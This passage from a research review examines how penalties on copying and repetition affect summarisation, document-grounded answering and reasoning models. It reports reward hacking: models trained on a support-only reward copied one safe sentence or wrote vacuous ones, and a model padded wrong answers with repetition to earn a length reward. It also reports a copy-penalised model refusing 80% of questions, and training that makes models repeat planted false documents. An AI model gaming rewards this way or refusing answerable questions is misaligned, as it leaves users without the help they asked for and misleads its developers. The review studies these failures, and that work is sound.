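Dreyer and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing their results with those of professional editors who read whole summaries and articles. Across seven sets of 150 summaries, the two groups' factuality rates correlated at 0.88. The method may still account for some of the measured decline, but probably not most of it.

### Has the tradeoff shrunk?

All the human-judged experiments described above used models that are now very old. Newer models probably make fewer errors at any given level of rewording, just as BERTSum made fewer than the pointer-generator, but it is less clear whether additional rewording still reduces their faithfulness as much.

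The closest recent test, *BLooP* (Iyer and Caragea, 2026), encouraged small open models to copy instead of using new wording. It added a constant to the logit of any token that would continue a 2-gram from the article. For Llama 3.1 8B the constant was 3, which multiplies a token's odds against an unpromoted one by about 20. The model then used fewer new phrases, reproducing 1.5% of the new 2-grams in the human summaries, down from 3.5%.

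Judges compared 50 pairs of summaries with and without this change. They rated the version with more copying as more faithful in nine pairs, less faithful in four, and equally faithful in 37. Iyer and Caragea call the improvement significant, but if the two versions were equally faithful, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about a quarter of the time. The result is compatible with a tradeoff that persists but is small for most articles, and also with no tradeoff at all. The models date from 2024 and are far weaker than the best current ones.

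Recent language models still copy more than people do in at least one task, writing very short summaries of scientific abstracts. *Not too long do read* (2025) found that researchers' summaries contained more new n-grams than those of any model tested. Llama 4 and gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, came closest to the researchers.

Letting a model reason before it writes does not reliably help either. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (Yuan and Zhang, 2025) compared eight ways of prompting models to reason, along with three models trained to reason, on eight datasets. The prompts often brought summaries closer to human ones but could make them less faithful, while the reasoning models' summaries tended to be more faithful but less like human ones. Giving the reasoning models more room to reason sometimes reduced their factual consistency. Because the study compares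 faithfulness with overall quality rather than with new wording, repeating Dreyer and colleagues' experiment on a current frontier model would be a more direct test.

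## What happens to answers based on supplied documents?

Unlike a summary, which covers a whole article, an answer may depend on one sentence of a long document. The model has to find that sentence and report it correctly, and a penalty on copying could interfere with either step. Most recent work on this concerns retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches for documents relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt.

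In the experiments so far, penalties on copying made models copy less, but usually also made their answers less complete or less like the reference answers. Small models trained to copy more followed documents much more closely, even when the documents were false.

### Training dialogue models to copy less

Li and colleagues ran the first relevant experiments in 2019, with the unlikelihood loss that penalises n-grams copied from the prompt. They trained a small model on 2.2 billion examples from Reddit and then fine-tuned it on three datasets. In one of these, Wizard of Wikipedia, the model continues a conversation with the help of supplied Wikipedia text. After ordinary training it tended to paste that text into its replies:

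| Training | F1 | N-grams copied from context | N-grams repeated within the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.368 | 44.1% | 1.4% |
| Penalty on copying | 0.346 | 22.9% | 3.7% |
| Penalty on self-repetition | 0.371 | 42.6% | 0.1% |
| Both penalties | 0.358 | 31.3% | 0.9% |
| Human replies | – | 16.0% | 0.1% |

F1 measures how many words a reply shares with the human reply to the same message:

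F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's words that appear in the human reply, and recall is the share of the human reply's words that appear in the model's. Suppose the human reply is "It had no effect in patients". The false reply "It had some effect in patients" shares five of its six words with it, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.83. The accurate reply "The medicine did nothing for human subjects" shares no words with it and scores zero on all three.

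The copying penalty lowered F1 by about 6%, but that doesn't show that the replies became less accurate. F1 measures word overlap with the human replies, which also borrowed words from the Wikipedia text, so a model that avoids copying the text will score lower even if it gets every fact right. Li and colleagues did not measure whether the replies were faithful to the text.

The penalised model also repeated itself more, perhaps because it replaced some of the copied text with its own earlier words. But on ConvAI2, a dataset of small talk between people with assigned personas, the same penalty reduced self-repetition from 2.1% to 0.7%.

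The aim was to match how much people copy, not to minimise copying. On Wizard of Wikipedia, the penalty closed about three quarters of the gap between the model and people. On ELI5, a set of questions with long answers, people took 0.9% of their n-grams from the context, and the penalised model took 0.8%. People copied about 18 times as often on Wizard of Wikipedia as on ELI5, so a model trained towards zero copying would come close to human behaviour on ELI5 but copy far less than people do on Wizard of Wikipedia.

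The copying penalty raised F1 on ELI5 from 0.130 to 0.163, but nearly all of the gain seems to come from less looping rather than less copying. The ordinary model's main fault was looping, and 61.7% of the n-grams in its answers were repeats. The copying penalty also cut this to 32.2%. A penalty on self-repetition alone cut it to 5.5% and raised F1 to 0.183, and adding the copying penalty raised F1 only to 0.184. Human judges preferred the answers of the model with the self-repetition penalty to those of the ordinary model, but they did not evaluate the model trained only against copying.

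### A copy penalty on newer models

Pham and colleagues trained four models with a reward for supported sentences minus the share of copied words, and one model began to refuse most questions. They tested the models on five sets of questions with supplied passages, and three of the sets were not used in training. A separate model, Gemma-4-31B, judged whether the passages supported the sentences that each model had written itself.

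In the table, "sentence credit" is the paper's alternative to the penalty. It gives no credit to copied, empty or unsupported sentences. The error rates are averages over the five sets, and exact match (the share of correct short answers found in the responses) is for ASQA only.

| Model | Errors: original | Errors: copy penalty | Errors: sentence credit | Exact match: original | Exact match: copy penalty | Exact match: sentence credit |
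|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.7% | 0.9% | 2.9% | 45.5% | 20.2% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 7.0% | 6.4% | 5.4% | 46.2% | 36.3% | 45.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.9% | 12.2% | 10.9% | 35.1% | 28.2% | 35.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.9% | 16.7% | 16.1% | 34.7% | 25.8% | 35.7% |

With the copy penalty, all four models made fewer errors in their own sentences but also gave fewer correct answers. Qwen3.5-9B had a very low error rate mostly because it wrote so little. It declined to answer 80% of the questions, and its average response shrank from 97 words to 29.

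The larger Llama model wrote more supported sentences of its own, 1.41 per answer instead of 1.06, but its answers were about a fifth shorter and contained fewer of the facts that the questions asked for. When the Llama models copied less, their sentences were more reliable but their answers were less complete.

Sentence credit avoided most of this harm. All four models copied less than before, and exact match stayed within about one point of its original level. People who checked Llama-3.1-8B's answers to 250 questions found 24.8% of its sentences unsupported, down from 33.2%.

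The gain in accuracy seems to come from checking each sentence against the passages, and probably not from the rule against copying. When Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with sentence credit but without that rule, copied words rose from 22% to 33%, yet the average error rate in the model's own sentences was slightly lower, at about 2.5%. The rule's benefit was that the model wrote more supported sentences of its own, at 3.0 per answer compared with 2.6 without it.

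### When a reward produces copying by accident

A reward for supported sentences can also increase copying, because a sentence copied from the passages almost always passes the check. Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward alone, with no copy penalty and no term to keep the model close to its starting point. On ASQA, the share of copied words rose from 38.8% to 72.8%, and four in five answers contained no sentence of the model's own.

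The model had learned to copy one safe sentence and stop. The checker accepted 98.9% of the sentences, but the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14, and exact match fell from 45.5% to 27.6%.

Llama-3.1-8B learned a different shortcut under the same reward. Its most frequent sentences were "A film was made" and "A song was released", and its exact-match score fell to 0.5%.

### Do answers that copy more contain fewer errors?

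Long and colleagues wanted to make models copy more from the supplied documents. They started with RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which people have marked the words that the documents don't support. Across 839 questions, each answered by six models, the models that copied more produced fewer unsupported words.

This comparison has only six data points, one per model, and the models differ in many other ways. A more capable model might quote more and make fewer mistakes for separate reasons.

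Pham and colleagues' analysis of individual sentences in RAGTruth is more informative. In the tenth of sentences with the least copied text, 13.7% contained an error. The rate fell steadily as copying increased, to 0.6% in the tenth with the most. People labelled the errors, so the bias of automatic checkers towards copied text can't explain the pattern.

It is still a correlation. Models probably copy when a passage states the answer outright and use their own words when they have to combine passages or draw an inference, which is harder to do correctly. Forcing a model to copy in the harder cases might not make it more accurate.

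### Prompting a model to copy

Long and colleagues wrote three prompting methods that make a model build its answer from the document's own text:

- In CP-Order, the model extracts the relevant sentences unchanged and then only decides their order.
- In CP-Link, it also writes short linking sentences of up to 15 words.
- In CP-Refine, one copy of the model writes an answer and another reviews it for copying, faithfulness, relevance and fluency. They repeat this for up to five rounds, or until the answer reaches a target copying score of 0.99.

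The copying score combines coverage, the share of words in copied fragments, with density, which rises with the length of those fragments:

score = 0.6 × coverage + min(density^0.25 ÷ 4, 0.4)

An answer needs a coverage of at least 98% to reach 0.99, and even at full coverage it needs a density of about 6. The score doesn't measure whether the answer is true. In the drug trial example, the false answer "The drug lowered blood pressure in patients" scores 0.98, while the accurate "The medicine did nothing for human subjects" scores 0.24. The reviewer can mark down the false answer only on other criteria.

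The next table compares these methods with a prompt that asks for ordinary answers with citations. Each cell gives a faithfulness score out of 100, averaged over two automatic checkers and three datasets. The number in brackets is perplexity, which measures how poorly GPT-2 predicts the text. Lower perplexity suggests more fluent writing.

| Model | Citations | CP-Order | CP-Link | CP-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
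| Mistral-7B | 60.5 (18.8) | 87.7 (47.3) | 89.3 (52.8) | 87.3 (21.0) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.4 (25.2) | 91.4 (29.2) | 82.0 (20.5) | 88.7 (21.1) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 81.6 (25.4) | 91.7 (34.7) | 86.8 (33.5) | 90.5 (22.7) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.6 (31.3) | 91.0 (40.3) | 80.5 (32.8) | 88.9 (26.1) |

Strict copying clearly makes answers less fluent. CP-Order joins sentences from different parts of a document, often without the usual connecting words, and for every model its answers have higher perplexity under GPT-2 than the ordinary answers. CP-Refine avoids this loss of fluency, and its faithfulness is less than three points lower. However, GPT-2's perplexity is only a rough guide to what people find readable.

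The faithfulness gains are probably somewhat inflated, because one of the two checkers, AlignScore, gave lower scores to accurate paraphrases of legal summaries in the test by Mujahid and colleagues.

Long and colleagues also had a language model compare the answers in pairs, looking for altered facts and invented connections between facts. For Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-V3, CP-Link did worst of the five methods in this comparison, below both prompts that didn't ask for copying. Its linking sentences are meant to add no facts, but joining two accurate quotations with "therefore" can add a claim that isn't in the document.

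### Training on copied answers

CopyPasteLLM is the system that Long and colleagues trained on answers of this kind, so that it would rely on the document without special prompts. They built the training data in four steps:

1. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model than the ones they trained, answered each question six times, with three ordinary prompts and the three copying methods.
2. Automatic filters removed answers that did badly on faithfulness, copying, relevance or fluency.
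3. A language model ranked the remaining answers, and the best copied answer became the preferred one.
4. If the dataset included a correct answer, the software added it to the end of the preferred response. It added wrong answers to the other copied responses, which became examples to avoid.

They then used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more probable relative to the other. The data came from only 365 questions, with about five pairs for each.

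The main test was FaithEval, a set of science questions with documents altered to support a false answer. The model chooses among several options, and the document's answer counts as correct.

| Starting model | Best rival method | CopyPasteLLM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 77.1% | 89.3% | 12.2 points |
| Llama-3-8B | 80.2% | 92.8% | 12.6 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.1% | 92.6% | 24.5 points |

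These gains are large for so little data, but the comparison favours CopyPasteLLM. Of its 365 training questions, 241 came from FaithEval. Long and colleagues left those questions out of the test, but the model had still been trained on questions of the same type. The 24.5-point gain on Llama-3.1-8B is also only over methods that involve no training, because Long and colleagues tested none of the competing trained methods on that model.

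ConFiQA, another set of questions with altered documents, is a fairer test because CopyPasteLLM didn't train on it. The Llama-3-8B version scored 5 to 9 points higher than the best rival that also hadn't trained on ConFiQA. A rival trained on 18,000 ConFiQA examples scored 5 to 8 points higher than CopyPasteLLM.

The FaithEval scores also come from a prompt that asks for a single letter. They show which source the model believed, and little about the answers it would write. When the models reasoned in writing and had to reproduce the document's answer, CopyPasteLLM's lead over the best rival was only 0.5 to 6.4 points. (Exact matches are hard to achieve on this test, because FaithEval's reference answers are long.)

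#### Does the copied text matter?

To test whether the copied text mattered, Long and colleagues trained another version on the same amount of data, using only answers from the ordinary prompts. CopyPasteLLM did better on all three parts of ConFiQA, most clearly when the model had to reason before committing to an answer. This is the best evidence that copied wording in the training examples helps beyond the general quality of the answers.

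The copied text wasn't enough by itself. Without step 4, in which the software adds a final answer, accuracy often fell close to that of the untrained model. A model trained this way might mention the right name in its reasoning without choosing it as its answer. The eight random seeds in these tests seem to have varied only how the models sampled their answers, so they give little indication of how much the results would change with another training run.

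Results on PubMedQA, which asks questions about medical abstracts, suggest that copying helps mainly when the evidence is clear. On questions where experts had independently agreed on the answer, accuracy rose from 75.5% to 86.9% for Llama-3-8B and from 76.8% to 84.6% for Llama-3.1-8B. On questions where the experts had first disagreed, it rose from 48.9% to 51.3% for one model and fell from 46.4% to 44.9% for the other. When the evidence is ambiguous, the abstract may have no sentence that settles the question, and so nothing useful to copy.

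CopyPasteLLM's training favours copying in general. *RecaLLM* (2026) describes a more selective reward, for a model that marks the passages it recalls from its context. The reward measures the overlap between those passages and the ones labelled as relevant:

overlap = 2 × shared characters ÷ (characters in the relevant passage + characters in the recalled passage)

If the relevant passage has 200 characters, the model scores 0.67 for recalling exactly half of it, and the same for recalling all of it along with 200 characters of unrelated text. A further penalty grows exponentially with the number of recalled passages per unit of text, which discourages the model from pasting in everything. The developer needs to know which passages are relevant to each training question, but nobody has labelled them in many document collections.

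### Trusting a false document

A model scores high on FaithEval or ConFiQA by giving the document's answer even when that answer is false. In the hardest part of ConFiQA, every step of the reasoning in the document is false. Llama-3.1-8B gave the document's answer there 15.5% of the time with an ordinary prompt that told it to rely on the document, and 83.5% of the time after CopyPasteLLM's training.

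Whether that is an improvement depends on the document. A tenant asking about a lease wants to know what it says, even if its notice period is unusual, but someone asking a search assistant about a drug dose wants to know if the page it found is wrong. A model with CopyPasteLLM's training would probably repeat an outdated or deliberately planted page more often than the original model.

Long and colleagues examined the models' internal activity and concluded that the training mostly makes the models rely less on their own knowledge and hardly changes how they process the document. If they are right, the training weakens a safeguard against incorrect documents as well as a source of error. They warn that the method can lead models to repeat errors in the document and that it assumes the document contains the answer.

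The same problem makes FaithEval scores hard to interpret. Llama-3.1-70B scored 55.2%, below the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B at 68.5%, and GPT-4o scored 47.5%. Larger models know more and may be more likely to reject a document that contradicts what they know. Rejecting it counts as a failure on FaithEval, so the score doesn't show whether a model overlooked the document or noticed that it was false.

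CopyPasteLLM also improved on unaltered documents, from an average of 90.3% to 95.7%, so its gains on false documents didn't come from doing worse on accurate ones. But none of these tests rewarded a model for reporting the document's claim and adding that it appears to be wrong, which would often be the most useful answer.

### Repetition penalties during generation

Most users can't retrain a model, but they can switch on a repetition penalty. In *RAP*, Huang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured how this penalty affects answers from nine open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. They raised the penalty from 1.0, which has no effect, to 1.3 in steps of 0.02.

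Their question-answering tests did use supplied documents. Each prompt included eight Wikipedia excerpts for WebQSP, a set of factual questions, and ten passages for MS MARCO, a set of search queries. They also ran both sets without documents and tested three models on translation.

Higher penalties generally reduced repetition and often made the answers worse, but the effect varied greatly between models. On MS MARCO, with a generic prompt and the passages supplied, Phi-3-mini's score dropped significantly once the penalty passed 1.14, while Llama-3-8B's score improved as the penalty rose.

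To choose a setting, Huang and colleagues multiply the ordinary score by a factor that falls as repetition increases:

RAP = performance × (1 − repeated share of the text)³

On a measure that accounts for both performance and repetition, a fully correct answer that is 37% repetition scores about 25%. When Llama-3-8B answered from supplied documents, choosing the penalty by this measure instead of by performance alone reduced repetition by 93% on WebQSP and 74% on MS MARCO, and reduced performance by 3.7% on both.

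That trade seems reasonable judged by performance, which here means agreement with a reference answer. Huang and colleagues did not measure whether the documents supported what the models wrote. WebQSP is also a weak test of whether a model uses its documents, because a model that can answer from memory could lose some of its ability to use documents without much effect on its score. Even with the penalty tuned, six of the nine models scored higher without documents than with them. Llama-3-70B, for example, scored 0.71 without documents and at most 0.54 with them.

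It is also uncertain whether the penalty covered the supplied passages. Huang and colleagues give the formula from *CTRL*, which does not penalize words for appearing in the prompt, but they ran the models in Hugging Face's library, which does by default. Unless they changed that setting, some of the lost performance may come from discouraging the model from copying names and numbers it needed.

Penalizing repetition in every answer is a poorly targeted remedy, because loops can be rare, though very long. With a generic prompt on MS MARCO, only 3.8% of Gemma-1.1-7B's answers contained repetition, but repeated text made up 91.5% of its total output. Putting the question in the chat format each model was trained on reduced repetition on both sets of questions, and it doesn't discourage the model from using words in the documents.

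No 2026 study seems to have tested these penalties directly in text-based RAG, but two related experiments are relevant. *Context Tokens are Anchors* (2026) tested n-gram penalties on models that take both images and text and fill in their output gradually rather than from left to right. The penalties reduced repetition but often lowered accuracy, probably because they forced the models to substitute other tokens.

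The other experiment concerns grammar correction, where a good output copies nearly all of the input. *Precision–Recall Trade-off on the Inference Level for LLMs in Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) found that repetition penalties above 1 lowered precision (the share of the model's changes that were right) and raised recall (the share of mistakes that it fixed) in every model tested. Values below 1, which encourage repetition, had the opposite effect in all of them. This is what one would expect if the penalty covers the input, because the model would then change more words, including some that were already correct.

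These effects appeared at settings between 0.97 and 1.03, much milder than the commonly recommended 1.2. An answer to a question copies far less of its source than a corrected sentence does, but the words it copies are often names and figures, and replacing those usually makes the answer wrong.

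## Do penalties on a model's own repetition improve its reasoning?

A reasoning model writes a trace, often thousands of tokens long, before it answers. If the trace gets stuck in a loop, the model can run out of space before it reaches an answer. Penalties on self-repetition can prevent this. In the clearest experiment, a penalty raised a model's accuracy from 13% to 56%. But the same model scored slightly above 56% after ordinary training, without the reward that had caused the repetition.

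### How reasoning models get stuck

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested open reasoning models on problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They counted a trace as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times. Every model looped at low temperature, where decoding is greedy or nearly so. Smaller models looped more, and most models looped more on harder problems. For example, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its attempts at hard problems and 13% at easy ones.

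That model had learned to reason by imitating traces from QwQ-32B, a larger model from Alibaba. The student looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for the teacher. A student that had learned the teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop just as rarely, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in learning.

They describe two ways in which such errors cause loops. In the first, the model has a choice between a next step that is hard to learn and an easy one that leads nowhere, such as restating a known fact. Suppose the teacher restates with probability p and otherwise takes the correct step. If the student can't tell the correct step from n − 1 others, it learns these probabilities:

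- restating: p
- each of the n possible steps: (1 − p)/n

Pipis and colleagues tested this with small transformers that learned to find paths through a graph. In the training data, the path went back to the start with probability 0.3 and took the correct branch with probability 0.7. If the model can't tell five branches apart, it splits the 0.7 evenly among them, giving each 0.14. Greedy decoding picks the most probable option, so it returns to the start every time, even though the training paths usually took the correct branch.

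OpenThinker3-1.5B did something similar on an AIME problem about pairing letters into two-letter words. It kept deriving that each word is a sorted pair, then repeated one sentence about it until the end. QwQ-32B, also using greedy decoding, made substantial progress when it took over just before the final loop.

In the second kind of loop, the model moves forward but keeps making the same mistake. On a problem about numbers divisible by 22, the student reached a contradiction, started again, and reached the same contradiction by the same route several times.

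*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoopBench, a test of 700 tasks that tend to cause loops, such as long division and logical paradoxes. Numerical loops, which repeat digits, were common in open models of every type. Statement loops, which repeat sentences, occurred on 4–45% of tasks in open reasoning models, but on less than 3% in models without reasoning training.

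These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because the tasks were chosen to cause looping. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 62% of LoopBench but on only two of the 30 AIME problems from 2025. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both now old, looped on about 5% of LoopBench with reasoning switched on and on none of the AIME problems.

Statement loops usually begin before any wording repeats. Duan and colleagues grouped the sentences in a trace by the model's internal activity and found that the model cycled through the same few groups while the sentences still differed. This tended to happen when the model could neither solve the problem nor stop working on it. Words such as "But" and "Wait" became unusually frequent just beforehand. Once the wording did repeat, the model predicted each next token with near certainty.

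### A length reward can pay for padding

Training can also teach a model to repeat itself. Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, wanted traces to grow in a controlled way during reinforcement learning. When they rewarded only correct answers, the traces grew until many hit the length limit, and accuracy collapsed. They therefore designed a reward that depends on length:

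reward = r_L + ½ · (r₀ − r_L) · (1 + cos(πL/L_max))

L is the length of the trace and L_max is the limit. The reward starts at r₀ for an empty trace and moves smoothly to r_L as the trace approaches the limit. For correct answers it falls from 2 to 1, which encourages brevity. For wrong answers it rises from −10 to 0, to encourage the model to keep thinking when it is unlikely to be right. A trace that reaches the limit gets −10 regardless. With their limit of 14,336 tokens, this gives:

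| Length of trace | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3,584 tokens | 1.85 | −8.54 |
| 7,168 tokens | 1.50 | −5.00 |
| 10,752 tokens | 1.15 | −1.46 |
| 14,336 tokens | −10 | −10 |

When a model can't solve a question, adding 7,168 tokens of filler after the first 3,584 raises its reward by about 7 points, whatever those tokens contain. That is far more than it can gain by shortening a correct answer.

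The cosine reward stabilised training, and scores improved. But with enough training, the model began to lengthen its reasoning traces on hard questions by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them. It also used "alternatively" less often, which suggests that it was trying fewer approaches. The problem was worst when training accuracy was low, since more of the model's answers were then wrong and could be lengthened this way.

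### Penalising the repeated tokens

Yeo and colleagues added a penalty on repeated n-grams. Unlike the common reward for unique n-grams, which gives the whole output one score, theirs marks the places where the repetition occurs:

1. Starting at the first token, take the next 40 tokens.
2. If the same 40 tokens have already occurred in the trace, give each of them a reward of −0.05.
3. Otherwise, remember them, move one token along and repeat.

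The first copy costs nothing. A token that belongs to several repeated 40-grams still gets −0.05 only once.

With the penalty, the model scored better on the benchmarks and wrote shorter traces. This comparison includes one training run with the penalty and one without. It also tests the penalty only alongside a reward that encourages padding, so it doesn't show whether the penalty would help a model trained without such a reward.

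Yeo and colleagues found that penalising the repeated tokens worked better than applying a single penalty to the whole trace, presumably because it targeted the fault directly. If a trace contains 3,000 tokens of sound reasoning followed by a loop, a single penalty at the end discourages the reasoning as well as the loop.

Marking the tokens isn't quite enough to prevent this, because reinforcement learning credits each token with the rewards that come after it. A discount factor γ limits how far back a reward reaches, by counting a reward k tokens later at only γᵏ of its value. In a loop with 7,168 penalised tokens and no discount (γ = 1), the penalties add up to −358, and every token before the loop receives the full amount. With γ at 0.99, the first token of the loop receives −5, but a token 500 places earlier receives only −0.03.

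Yeo and colleagues compared three discount factors for the penalty while leaving the correctness reward undiscounted. The model was Llama-3.1-8B, which they had first trained on traces from an early version of QwQ-32B:

| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50.4% | 3.5% | 20.6% | 32.4% |
| Penalty with γ = 1 | 55.7% | 5.0% | 25.7% | 34.5% |
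| Penalty with γ = 0.999 | 58.0% | 4.6% | 26.0% | 36.5% |
| Penalty with γ = 0.99 | 57.8% | 3.8% | 24.5% | 33.3% |

They conclude that a lower discount factor enforces the penalty more effectively. The table only partly supports this. A factor of 0.999 did best on three of the four tests, but 0.99, which they used in most of their other experiments, did worse than no discount on three of the four.

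One possible reason is that at 0.99, the penalties that reach any one token total at most 5, less than the 7 points that padding can earn. At 0.999, they can total 50. The differences between the rows are also small enough that another training run might change the order.

Discounting the correctness reward in the same way clearly hurt performance. With both discount factors at 0.99, the score on MATH-500 fell to 47.9%, below its level before reinforcement learning. At that setting, a step taken 1,000 tokens before a correct answer gets almost no credit for it. The model began to abandon approaches that didn't quickly lead to an answer, and used "alternatively" more often. More switching between approaches, like less repetition, is therefore not a reliable sign of good reasoning.

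### Rescuing a model from collapse

Rui, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the effect of a repetition penalty most clearly, in *Optimizing Inference-Time Compute for Medical Reasoning via Uncertainty Quantification*. Their method, AdaThink-Med, trains a model to answer easy medical questions briefly and reason longer about hard ones. It estimates difficulty from how often the model is right and how certain it is. The method gives a bonus to short correct answers on easy questions. For hard questions, it rewards longer wrong answers more than shorter ones to encourage further exploration, but this can also reward padding.

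When they trained Llama-3.1-8B in this way, it fell into loops and filled all the space available. They then added the n-gram penalty from Yeo and colleagues. The table shows averages over six sets of medical questions:

| Training | Accuracy | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 56.72% | 410 tokens |
| AdaThink-Med without the penalty | 13.26% | 1,024 tokens |
| AdaThink-Med with the penalty | 55.59% | 64 tokens |

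The model was useless without the penalty. Adding the penalty made it good, but still about one point less accurate than ordinary training did. Its answers were less than a sixth as long, but that gain came from the length reward, and the penalty only made the reward safe to use.

Rui and colleagues didn't need the penalty for Qwen2.5-7B. Without it, AdaThink-Med reached 54.99% accuracy with 106-token answers, compared with 54.74% and 497 tokens for ordinary GRPO. They don't know why the two models differ. A developer can't assume that a penalty that helped one model will help another.

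The cosine reward, also tested as a rival method, gave an average accuracy of 38.1% and a length of 974 tokens, close to the limit, which looks like more padding. However, the paper lists identical figures for Llama and Qwen on every test, so at least one set is probably a mistake.

### Why single-token penalties fail on long traces

Users who can't retrain a model have to deal with loops during decoding. Most developers of reasoning models recommend a higher temperature, according to Pipis and colleagues. Ginart and colleagues report that the usual recommendation for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ is a temperature of 0.5 to 0.7 or more. More randomness gives the model more chances to leave a loop, and it largely removed looping in the AIME experiments.

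Sampling at a higher temperature doesn't repair what the model failed to learn. At high temperatures, the OpenThinker3 students still wrote much longer traces than their teacher. Duan and colleagues found that numerical loops persisted even at a temperature of 1. Sampling also makes it harder to get the same output from the same input every time, which some users need, for instance for debugging.

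The standard penalties are a poor alternative. Ginart and colleagues ran QwQ-32B on an AIME question with greedy decoding and a frequency penalty of 0.3. The model repeated one token until the accumulated penalty pushed its logit below another token's, then repeated that other token instead. If a token's logit starts 6 points above the next highest, for example, a penalty of 0.3 per use allows about 20 repetitions before the model switches.

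A repetition penalty accumulates on tokens that every sentence needs, such as full stops, spaces and common words. After a few thousand tokens, it effectively bans them, so the model has to use worse substitutes and the text becomes incoherent.

The repetition penalty from *CTRL*, which doesn't grow with use, has a different weakness. Late in a long trace, the model has already used nearly all the tokens that would continue a loop or end it, so the penalty does little to favour one over the other. Making the penalty stronger doesn't solve this. Ginart and colleagues found far more degenerate repetition at 1.5, the highest setting they tested, than at the usual 1.2.

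A presence penalty doesn't grow with use either and should have much the same problem. It leaves the ranking among used tokens unchanged and favours only tokens that haven't yet appeared in the trace, which in a long mathematical argument are mostly words that don't belong.

### The Lempel-Ziv penalty

Ginart and colleagues based their alternative on Lempel-Ziv compression, the method behind file formats such as gzip. A compressor of this kind saves space by replacing a repeated run with a pointer that records how far back the earlier copy is and how long it is. Text that repeats itself therefore adds few bits to the compressed file, while a new word adds many. The Lempel-Ziv penalty favours tokens that would add more bits. Before each new token, the software

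1. takes the latest 32 tokens and the 512 tokens before them;
2. finds the longest run at the end of the text that also occurs in those 512 tokens;
3. calculates how many bits each possible next token would add to the compressed text;
4. multiplies that number by 0.15 and adds the result to the token's logit.

Step 3 has three cases, where l is the length of the matching run and d is its distance back:

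- A token that isn't in the window adds log₂ of the vocabulary size.
- A token that is in the window but doesn't continue the match adds log₂ of its own distance back.
- A token that continues the match adds log₂(1 + (d − l − 1)/(l · d)) − 1.

For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the formula gives these values:

| Possible next token | Bits | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|
| Not in the window | 17.0 | +2.55 |
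| In the window 100 tokens back, doesn't continue the match | 6.6 | +1.00 |
| Continues a one-token match 100 tokens back | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Continues a 20-token match 100 tokens back | −0.9 | −0.14 |

Only the differences between tokens' penalties matter. The penalty lowers the score of a token that continues the 20-token match by 2.7 points relative to an unused token, which divides its odds against that token by about 15. The penalty doesn't build up over the whole trace, because anything that leaves the window stops counting. A full stop that the model has written 1,000 times gets no larger penalty than one it has written twice, if the latest matches are the same.

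The penalty hardly grows with the length of the match under Ginart and colleagues' formula, although they say it grows quickly. The last two rows of the table differ by only 0.14, so the penalty depends mainly on whether a token continues the match at all.

They tested the Lempel-Ziv penalty on QwQ-32B and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, using AIME problems and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They identified degenerate traces using both a search for exact repeats and a judgement by GPT-4o. The frequency penalty failed badly even at low settings. With the best repetition penalty, up to about 4% of traces still degenerated at low temperatures, while almost none did at any temperature with the Lempel-Ziv penalty.

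With the Lempel-Ziv penalty, QwQ-32B scored about 61–64% on GPQA at every temperature tested. Without it, the model scored below 60% at the lowest temperatures and slightly above 60% at higher ones. The penalty made greedy decoding about as accurate as sampling, which is useful to anyone who needs repeatable output. But there is little sign that it made the model reason better than it already could at the recommended temperature.

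It also slows a 32-billion-parameter model by only 0.03%. But the right strength may be hard to find. Ginart and colleagues say that 0.1 was sometimes too low and 0.2 sometimes too high, which leaves a narrow range for a model they haven't tested.

The penalty probably works by stopping loops from forming, because it is too weak to break an established one. Its effect is limited to about 2.7 points, whereas a model deep in a loop assigns the next token a probability near 1. Mahaut and Franzon compared loops that small Pythia models fell into after ordinary text with identical loops induced by showing the models the repeated phrase twice. The induced loops began with low probabilities that rose steeply, while the spontaneous ones had high probabilities from the first repetition. A penalty of fixed size might therefore stop one kind of loop and not the other, even when the text is the same.

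### Repetition that reasoning needs

Sound reasoning is repetitive. A solution uses the same variable names throughout, restates an equation before changing it, and goes back over a step to check it. Some correct answers consist of repetition, such as the decimal expansion of 1/7. A penalty has to discourage loops without discouraging any of this repetition.

Penalties on single tokens can't distinguish useful restatement from looping, but penalties on long runs do better. Yeo and colleagues penalize repeated runs of 40 tokens, so a model can restate a short equation such as x² + 3x − 4 = 0 any number of times without penalty, provided the surrounding text differs. If the model writes the equation over and over with nothing in between, the copies soon form a repeated 40-token run and the penalty applies.

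The rule penalizes longer repeated passages more heavily. Suppose a model writes out a 60-token system of equations and later copies it exactly to check its work. The penalty for the second copy is 60 × 0.05, or 3 points before any discount, while a correct answer earns at most 2. The model could learn to check its work without restating the equations, or to reword them each time, which in mathematics risks changing the meaning.

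Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a narrower rule in *NPG-Muse*. They trained models on difficult graph problems, such as finding the shortest round trip between airports, and subtracted 1 from the reward if any string of at least 20 characters occurred five times in a row. A model can copy a long list of distances twice, or ten times with other text in between, without penalty. They chose these settings after looking at real outputs, to avoid penalising valid reasoning.

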